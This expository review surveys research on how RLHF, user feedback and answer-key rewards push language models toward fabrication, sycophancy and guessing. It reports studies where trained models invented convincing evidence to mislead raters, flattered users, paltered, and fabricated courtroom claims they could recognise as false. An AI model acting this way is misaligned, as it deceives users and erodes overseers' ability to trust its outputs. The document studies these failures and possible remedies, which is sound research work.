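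However, Caution did not detect the arithmetic mistake. The solution left out the format that the instructions required for the final number, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why the predictor flagged it as unusual. A solution with the same mistake and the right format might have kept its place.

The method penalizes unfamiliar answers, so it can only catch a falsehood that looks unusual. An invented engineer in an otherwise ordinary sentence about a footbridge does not. If the policy habitually fills gaps with invented details, such sentences will be common among the answers used to train the predictor, and they will count as familiar. An answer that gives only the river and the year and says the rest is unknown could be the unusual one, so the penalty could fall on the honest answer. Yu and colleagues did not test questions on which the policy should abstain.

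## Training on the approval of raters and users, from 2024

When a policy exploits a quirk of its reward model, such as a bias toward very long answers, people who read its outputs can usually see that something is wrong. A policy that learns to persuade those readers is harder to catch. Starting in 2024, several teams tested whether training on approval produces such policies, and whether it makes models more likely to make up information they lack.

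### Raters working against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared how often people approved a model's answers with how often the answers were right, before and after RLHF. They used two tasks whose answers a computer can check. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) and argued for its choice. In the second, from the APPS dataset, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. A program counted as correct if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average.

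They ran the training on passage questions twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions and once with a model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. There was too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they watched how people check programs. People mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This score correlated with the eventual human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

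The human study took 150 hours. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge the answer to each question about a passage, with access to the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

In all three set-ups, approval rose but correctness barely changed. In the table, the false-positive rate is the percentage of wrong answers that raters approved, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

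| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after (%) | False-positive rate, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

In the first row, raters did worse than chance at choosing between two answers. Some of their extra errors must have been rejections of correct answers. If correctness stayed level, a 6.0-point rise in approval and a 15.6-point rise in errors mean that wrongly approved answers increased by 10.8 points and wrongly rejected ones by 4.8. By the same calculation, practically all the extra errors in programming were wrong programs that raters approved.

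Wen and colleagues found that between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. Raters also kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on passages and spending slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled people much less often.

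The model already invented evidence before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater agreed because of the statistics. The trained model's wrong programs could also pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, and they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made their mistakes harder to find by reading.

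A probe, which is a program that reads a model's internal activations, might catch what a person misses. In earlier work, a probe almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model, and it did little better than chance.

### What the policy and the grader could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026) originally meant to build on this experiment. They reran the passage task with the original code and noticed that the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Even the starting model that Wen's team released chose B 88.5% of the time.

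They found two likely causes in the code. First, it cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the policy. When they had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. Second, the code gave the reward model the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The policy therefore usually could not work out the right answer from its input, and the reward model could not check whether an answer was right.

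Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they again shortened the stories and hid them from the grader, but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward increased, so they concluded that the reward hacking had gone.

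That conclusion depends on their definition of reward hacking, which requires reward to go up while accuracy goes down. A policy that guesses between two answers has very little accuracy to lose. It could learn to back its guesses with better invented quotations and still be right about half the time. Detecting that would take people, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not rerun the version with the task-specific reward model, which produced the worst rater errors, although that reward model never saw the story either.

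They only explored the programming task. The experiment's code for that task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that raters found hard to read. These defects are smaller than those in the passage task, and nobody has shown that the programming result disappears without them.

Wen's team replied that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often cannot check long sources. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned it. The objection is strong because the paper presented its results as a consequence of standard RLHF, and a developer would normally try to give the policy the text it is asked about. When both models had the text, training on approval greatly improved accuracy.

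The faulty set-up does resemble the footbridge example, because the policy mostly lacked the fact, the grader could not look it up, and the task offered no way to abstain. The original passage results are therefore poor evidence about tasks on which a policy can learn to be right. They may be better evidence about questions it cannot answer, but even there a newer model did not show the same decline.

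### Honesty when the model has the facts

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, found that RLHF improved both honesty and helpfulness. They adapted a psychology experiment so that the model plays a guide to tourists picking mushrooms. Each colour and each pattern has a tastiness value, and a mushroom's value is the sum of the two. Only the guide knows these values. The guide may make one statement about one feature, and the tourist then picks one of three mushrooms.

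Suppose that red is worth 0, blue −2 and spots +1. "Red is +1" is false, but it helps a tourist who might otherwise pick a blue mushroom. "Spots are +1" is true, but it does harm if the only spotted mushroom is blue. Liu and colleagues scored a true statement as 1 and a false one as −1 for honesty, and scored helpfulness by the expected value of the mushroom that the tourist would choose. They then estimated how much weight each model gave to the two, using

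$$U = \lambda\, U_{\text{helpfulness}} + (1-\lambda)\, U_{\text{honesty}}.$$

A model with $\lambda = 0$ cares only about making true statements, and one with $\lambda = 1$ only about the tourist's choice.

Two model families, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, could be compared with and without RLHF. In each, the version with RLHF more often made both true statements and helpful ones. In a second experiment, the model could only make a given statement or stay silent, and the statements put honesty and helpfulness in conflict. Both models favoured helpfulness over honesty without RLHF and were more balanced with it.

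Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the estimated weight on helpfulness from 0.68 to 0.90 for Llama 2 with RLHF, and from 0.50 to 0.85 for Mixtral with RLHF. Most models made more false statements when they reasoned first, and far more of those false statements were helpful. The evidence for a shift was very strong in four of the seven models. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo hardly shifted, and in this open choice of statements they stayed truthful with or without reasoning.

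These results are compatible with Wen's because the two teams measured different things. The guide always has the full table of values in its prompt, so the experiment doesn't test what it does when it lacks a fact. Helpfulness here also means that the tourist ends up with a better mushroom, whereas a rater's approval only shows that the answer seemed good. The RLHF comparison therefore gives some reason to think that ordinary preference training teaches models to report facts they have been given, but it provides little evidence about whether they will admit when they don't know something.

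### Rating advice before and after the outcome

Most ratings come before anyone knows how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this timing gives a model an incentive to mislead, because a person who rates advice immediately is rating their prediction of how it will turn out, and the advice itself can change that prediction.

Write $z$ for the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ for the facts of the matter, and $U(s,z)$ for how well things are expected to go when someone in state $z$ acts on those facts. The two kinds of rating then correspond to

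$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right] \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\left[U(s,z)\right].$$

In both cases, the conversation affects what the user does. In the first, it also affects the user's beliefs about the facts, $b$, so a model can raise the rating by making the user too optimistic. In the second, the facts come from $P_W$, a simulator that does not take the conversation as input.

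In an invented example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three in the shop has it. Buying an unsuitable set is worth −1 to the customer, buying the cheapest suitable one is worth 1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The assistant falsely claims that the cheapest set is 8K, and the customer is 90% sure that this is true. The customer's expected value from buying it is therefore $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, while an honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0. If the customer rates the assistant immediately, the false claim scores 0.8 points higher than the honest answer. If the customer rates it after delivery, when the set turns out not to be 8K, the false claim scores 1 point lower.

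Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop. The assistant saw a table with the price and eight features of three products, with some entries marked "not specified", and the customer had to ask for this information. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, chose whether to buy, and compared two versions of the service. In one condition, it gave its verdict at the end of the conversation; in the other, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers call the second method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

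When a model was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while the true value to the customer fell below zero. With training on simulated hindsight, both rose. When a customer asked for 8K resolution and no product had it, the model trained on immediate feedback answered that two products did, while the model trained on simulated hindsight answered that none did.

They then tested both assistants on 200 people, who rated the service once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

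| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the first row would have judged the two assistants equally good. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well it had served them.

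The people in this test chose from a few set questions and read answers the models had generated in advance, so they could not ask the assistant for more details. Training also used no human ratings. The test is still relevant here because the two assistants differed in when the simulated customer judged them.

Applying the method to open questions is harder because the simulator has to produce an outcome. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator's errors do not depend on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting its answer to match them. This would help even in the footbridge example. If the simulator gave a particular engineer a one-in-four chance of being the designer and sampled the facts anew for each simulation, a policy that named him would be wrong in about three out of four simulations. But if the simulator, like the policy, gave his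 name an unjustifiably high probability, it would keep confirming the invented answer. Liang and colleagues did not test questions like this one, and they acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

### When the product information is missing

Much the same team reused the shop scenario in *Machine Bullshit*, which introduced the index of indifference to truth described earlier. Liang and colleagues took an assistant trained on immediate feedback and varied only whether its product data listed the feature the customer wanted as present, absent or unspecified for the cheapest product. Another language model then classified the assistant's claim about the feature. The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B before and after training.

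| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the feature was present | Said it was unknown | Claimed it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Unspecified | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

Of these experiments, the one in the middle row is closest to the footbridge case. Before training, the assistant admitted most of the time that it did not know. Afterwards it did so in fewer than one case in ten, and usually told the customer what he hoped to hear. In the bottom row, the assistant contradicted information in its own prompt, which is closer to knowingly saying something false. The odds of a false or unsupported "yes" rose about 21-fold when the information was missing and about 16-fold when it was unfavourable.

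Training also made the assistant's positive claims much less informative. If the three situations are equally common, as they were in this test, the assistant's table supported 73% of these claims before training and 39% afterwards.

The model's beliefs still seem to have tracked the facts. Liang and colleagues estimated those beliefs by asking about the same matter in a multiple-choice question, and found that the model's claims had become less closely tied to them. The index rose by 0.285 on its scale from 0 to 1.

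In the shop, training also increased misleading statements that are not plainly false. Unverified claims rose by 55.6%, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, rose by 57.8%. A grader that checked every sentence for truth would miss the paltering. In a regression, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 in value to the customer before training and 0.89 after, while the loss associated with unverified claims hardly changed.

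These categories are less reliable than the counts in the table. When people labelled the texts, their agreement was barely above chance (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect), although the judging model matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time. The effect was also much smaller outside the shop, where the four forms of misleading language rose by only 8% to 10% across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant. Step-by-step prompting increased paltering and empty rhetoric in the models tested, which fits the mushroom results.

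In the shop experiments, a small model was rewarded only for the customer's immediate satisfaction. Commercial developers combine many signals, including some for correctness, so their products would not necessarily show the same rise from 21% to 85%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in real products. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from the judgments of paid annotators. OpenAI described one case in which user feedback probably played a part.

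OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, between 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour, and that the clicks probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. It called this an early assessment and reported no test that isolated the effect of the clicks.

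The checks before release mostly relied on the same kind of approval. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy.

The failure here was flattery, and OpenAI's account does not mention the model inventing facts to fill gaps. The two problems can have a common cause, since a user who believes an invented designer's name may click the thumbs-up as readily as one who enjoys a compliment. Flattery is easy to see in an answer, and a few days of ordinary use exposed it, but a false name in a plausible sentence could go unnoticed for much longer. At the time, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress,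 and the results did not directly block a release. It later promised to treat both problems as grounds for blocking one.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This plan resembles the hindsight remedy and has the same limitation, which is that later ratings can correct only the mistakes users eventually discover.

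### Paying only for persuasion

Training on approval usually rewards a model at least partly for being right, because people catch some mistakes. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) removed that reward by training a model to change its listener's mind. They used records of trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of voting to convict, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

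Any claim about the evidence that has no basis in the fixed list counts as a fabrication. With a stubborn juror, who starts at a probability of 0.1, the prosecutor fabricated about one claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. Training increased the average rise in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Fabrication appeared in 73% of trials when the prosecutor trained against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials when it trained against a stubborn one.

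Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief. The reward didn't distinguish these methods from fabrication, which had one of the strongest associations.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the prosecutor recognised its own fabrications. They collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asked models from every stage whether each claim was an accurate fact about the case. One claim concerned the trial of Francis Smith, who shot Thomas Millwood in 1804 during a scare about a ghost in Hammersmith, and stated that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. In one version of the test, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, the judge interrupted the trial to ask the question and required a truthful answer.

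The models rejected some of the fabrications and accepted others as true. Wei and colleagues call the rejected ones deception, because the model makes a claim it can recognise as unsupported, and the accepted ones hallucination. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, so they had become more blatant. But models from later in training were worse at recognising the same fabrications, and all the models did worse when the judge asked during the trial.

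The result from inside the trial is hard to interpret, because a prosecutor that knew its claim was false but wanted to keep up its case would also tell the judge the claim was true. The test would count this as a failure to recognise that the claim was false. The answers to questions asked outside the trial are cleaner evidence, and they also point to both causes. But a model that can reject a claim when asked about it may not have checked the claim when writing it.

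Telling the prosecutor which strategies were acceptable reduced its use of unacceptable ones at first, but training brought them back. The model sometimes identified a strategy as forbidden in its written reasoning just before using it.

Penalizing misaligned strategies worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind used in a trial, which reduced the number of kinds per trial by 55% to 57%. The gain in persuasion was smaller, at 26% to 27%. Adding a stronger model's examples of honest persuasion before this training brought the reduction to 72% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger one, and also made the models somewhat more persuasive.

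Coercive tactics fell more than distortions of the evidence did, perhaps partly because the penalty for fabrication is the same whether the prosecutor invents one claim or six. The same language model determined when the penalty applied and counted the strategies afterwards, so some of the improvement could come from fabrications that it no longer detected.

Finally, Wei and colleagues also trained the prosecutors to tell real evidence from invented evidence, without penalizing them for inventing it. The prosecutors became almost perfect at spotting fabrications but used nearly as many misaligned strategies as before.

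## Answer keys that give no credit for "I don't know", from 2025

By 2025 many developers were using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), mostly in mathematics and programming, to train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. RLVR replaces the reward model in RLHF with a program that compares the model's final answer with a known correct one. The program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a model that doesn't know the answer can still gain by guessing. Length, tone and invented quotations can persuade a rater, but they don't raise this score.

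### Why a perfect checker still rewards guessing

With a perfect checker ($d = 1$), the earlier formula for the value of a guessed item becomes

$$1 - (1-p)(1+c) = p - c(1-p).$$

An ordinary answer key doesn't penalize wrong answers ($c = 0$), so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, as in the earlier example. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if a grader gives only 0 or 1, and always gives 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer.

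Training can make guessing a habit. Suppose a policy tries eight times to name the footbridge's designer, abstaining twice and guessing six times, with one guess correct. GRPO, a common training method for reasoning models, compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, which is 1/8 here. The correct guess is 7/8 above the average, so training makes it more likely. The two abstentions and five wrong guesses are each 1/8 below, so training discourages all seven equally. If every guess had been wrong, all eight attempts would have scored zero and the policy would have learned nothing from them. Because an abstention always earns zero, it can never score above its group's average.

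A penalty changes this. By the earlier rule, guessing then pays only when $p$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$, so a developer who wants the model to answer only above some confidence $t$ can set the penalty to

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. (The preprint by Kalai and colleagues prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The table shows the average score for answering at three invented levels of confidence. The model might assign a 95% probability to its answer about the river, 60% to the bridge having three spans, because most bridges of its size do, and 25% to its answer about the designer.

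| Threshold, $t$ | Penalty, $c$ | River (95% sure) | Spans (60% sure) | Designer (25% sure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.80 | −0.60 | −2.00 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.50 | −3.00 | −6.50 |

Abstaining always scores 0, so the model should answer whenever its expected score for answering is positive. A grader could set the same thresholds without penalties by giving $t$ points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer.

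### Where the guesses come from

Kalai and colleagues also ask why a language model would produce false statements in the first place, even if everything in its training text were true. Their argument links generating true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test made up of true statements from the training distribution and an equal number of plausible falsehoods picked at random. The model sorts them by a simple rule, under which a statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the rate at which it generates falsehoods satisfies

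$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after the first stage of training, when the model learns to continue text, because otherwise rescaling some of its probabilities would improve its fit to the text.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about 0.005. If $\delta$ is negligible, a model that sorts 10% of such statements wrongly must generate falsehoods at least 19% of the time. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so it sorts spellings well and rarely misspells a word. But birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can do little better than chance when a person's birthday is missing from the training text.

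Kalai and colleagues use the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how many facts it is missing, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to state false birthdays for at least 20% of the questions. The name of a footbridge's designer is the same sort of fact if it appears in only one county history.

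This bound applies to models before any further training. Kalai and colleagues stress that falsehoods are not inevitable after that. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make up an answer, though it would have to be miscalibrated in the sense of $\delta$. Later training could therefore, in principle, teach a model to admit its gaps. This has largely not happened, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how the field scores its models.

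### What the main benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten prominent public benchmarks, which developers use to compare their models, score "I don't know". Nine give it no credit, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). The exception, WildBench, uses another language model to mark answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a fabrication. Four of the ten benchmarks use a language model in grading, and it can sometimes mark a wrong answer as correct.

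A model that guesses when unsure will outscore, on all nine benchmarks, a similar model that always signals its uncertainty correctly and abstains. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination will not help much while the main benchmarks continue to reward guessing. Giving the model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds no clear answer.

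OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanies the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest follow from them.

| SimpleQA result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
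| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

A leaderboard that reports only accuracy ranks the older o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini makes almost three times as many false claims. Deducting more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order. With a deduction of 1 point, both models would score lower than a model that never answers, because even gpt-5-thinking-mini is right on only 46% of the questions it attempts. The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy a single model would lose by abstaining more. It does show that a developer can remove most of the errors while giving up very little accuracy.

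### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target to the instructions for each question. For example, the instructions could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and that a wrong answer loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. This is an *open-rubric* evaluation, since the model can see how it will be graded. Some human exams have worked the same way, including older versions of the American SAT and the Indian engineering entrance exam, JEE.

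Earlier tests had penalised wrong answers, mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues give two reasons for stating the penalty. If it is hidden, developers will disagree about the right one, since a model that abstains often does best under a high penalty and one that rarely abstains does best under a low penalty. If the instructions state it, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. They call this behavioural calibration, and an auditor can check for it by comparing the rates of right and wrong answers at several thresholds. OpenAI has released code for a similar comparison. According to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the code gives four leading models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining.

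Kalai and colleagues also propose adding these targets to benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, instead of building new ones. Ideally, the penalty for a mistake would reflect the harm it does, but that harm depends on the user and the application, so they settle for thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary but visible.

This analysis best fits questions with a single answer. For longer answers, the framework counts any response with at least one falsehood as an error, though Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural. By that rule, an answer to the footbridge request with one invented item would score the same as one with four. Once a model had guessed the designer, guessing the number of spans as well would add little risk of a lower score.

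### Training on answer keys and the loss of abstention

If an ordinary answer key rewards guessing, models should abstain less after training on one. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* on four small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with known answers, and told it in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. A correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer or an abstention earned 0.

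They then tested the models on three sets of problems that nobody could answer. The first came from UMWP, an existing collection of unanswerable word problems. For the second, they had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems, usually by deleting or blurring a necessary condition. One original problem is about 1,000-element subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015. The altered version mentions only "some positive integers", so the requested average can't be determined. People checked all 246 altered problems used in this test. The third set, SelfAware, contains factual questions with no known answer, such as where all the aliens live.

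On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained in 30% of cases before training and 8% afterwards. Rates fell for the other models too. After training, none of the four abstained more than 16% of the time on any of the three sets, and nine of the twelve rates were 2% or lower. But the rates were not high before training either, with averages between zero and about 20%. The measure is also strict and counts only an "I don't know" in the final answer box. A model that explained in its working that a number was missing and then boxed a guess would count as not abstaining, which is fair for a user who reads only the result.

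When Shi, Zhao and Song replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85% of the UMWP problems. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 90% to 85%. Abstention improved about as much in two of the other three models, but barely changed in the smallest at this proportion. So the earlier loss of abstention does not mean that these models were unable to abstain.

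But this reward still favours guessing when a question has an answer the model doesn't know, because abstaining scores zero, the same as a mistake. The footbridge request is one such question. The tests don't cover this case, since the only answerable questions in them are mathematical or scientific, and the factual ones are all unanswerable. After the change, the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models abstained on 94% and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. They may have learned to recognise such questions, or they may have started abstaining on factual questions in general.

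*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions. It tests 20 models on 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 questions that call for an abstention. Some of the questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or concern events after the model's training. Others lack a necessary detail, as when a user says a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't mention its weight. An abstention can be a plain "I don't know", a request for clarification, or an answer to only part of the question, so the sparse answer about the footbridge would count. A small Llama model judged whether each response was an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

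Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from. When the right response was to abstain, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy on answerable questions had improved. On some problems with a missing number, a reasoning model made up the number and continued.

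DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 are only indirect evidence about answer keys, because they learned to reason by imitating other models' written reasoning. Neither went through reinforcement learning against a key in the stage that Kirichenko and colleagues compared, although DeepSeek R1, which supplied the examples, had. Tülu 3, an open model, allows a more direct test because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Its appropriate abstention mostly rose as it learned from written examples and then from people's preferences, and fell after the final stage, RLVR on mathematics and instructions with checkable results. But for questions with missing context, the sharpest fall came in the first stage, before any answer key was involved. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included few such questions.

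Letting s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512 raised its accuracy, but its rate of abstention stayed level on one dataset and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The written reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. Some of these answers are therefore closer to knowing falsehoods than to innocent errors, because the model has information that should have stopped it from answering and does not share it with the user.

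### Stating a penalty of 100

An open-rubric test can immediately improve a model's answers only if the model responds to the penalty stated in its instructions. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested this in *Honesty over Accuracy* with 11 leading models on school mathematics (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA). They told each model that it could abstain, asked it to maximise its expected score, and set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. A control condition had no penalty.

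The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of their answers wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty for wrong answers rose. For example, a model that answers every question and gets 90% right would average 0.8 points per question at a penalty of 1, 0.4 at 5, −1.6 at 25, and −9.1 at 100. Abstaining every time would score zero. Models tuned for reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, did no better than the others and were sometimes among the least responsive to the penalty.

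Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that instructions cannot override a habit formed over thousands of training steps. Overconfidence could also explain why answer rates stayed flat as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but a model that is certain of its wrong answers would keep giving them whatever the penalty. Overconfidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then answered anyway.

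Kirichenko and colleagues found that describing the situations in which a model should not answer did lead both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain more often when appropriate, without many more unnecessary abstentions. Recognising a described situation, such as a question with a missing detail, may be easier for a model than comparing its confidence with a number. The kind of question probably matters too. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained half the time, but working through a mathematics problem nearly always gives a model some number to offer.

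Judging by the penalty sweep, new instructions alone would change which model ranks highest, but a model trained to answer everything would mostly keep doing so until developers also changed its training. They could, for instance, build the penalty into the reward, as Mohamadi and colleagues go on to do.

### Would new scoring rules change the models?

Mohamadi and colleagues trace the idea of letting a program decline to answer to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on selective classification, in which a program classifies an item only when its confidence is high enough. Researchers have studied the trade-off between mistakes and "don't know" responses ever since. OpenAI concedes that the idea is not new, but replies that its point concerns the main scoreboards, where the idea has had little influence. That reply is fair, but it makes the proposal depend on persuading benchmark owners and developers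 to change their habits. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of the field which found that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to gain adoption.

Users might also prefer a model that always gives them an answer. Mohamadi and colleagues say that RLHF can treat an abstention as unhelpful. Similarly, raters slightly preferred plain statements to hedged ones, and customers in the simulated shop were satisfied with answers that later proved false. A stated threshold partly addresses this objection, because anyone who wants the model's best guess can set it to zero. Users who want reliable answers may lose little, since in the SimpleQA figures the model that abstained on half the questions gave only two fewer correct answers per hundred. But neither point helps a company whose customers judge its product by how often it answers, which is roughly the position OpenAI was in with its thumbs-up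 clicks.

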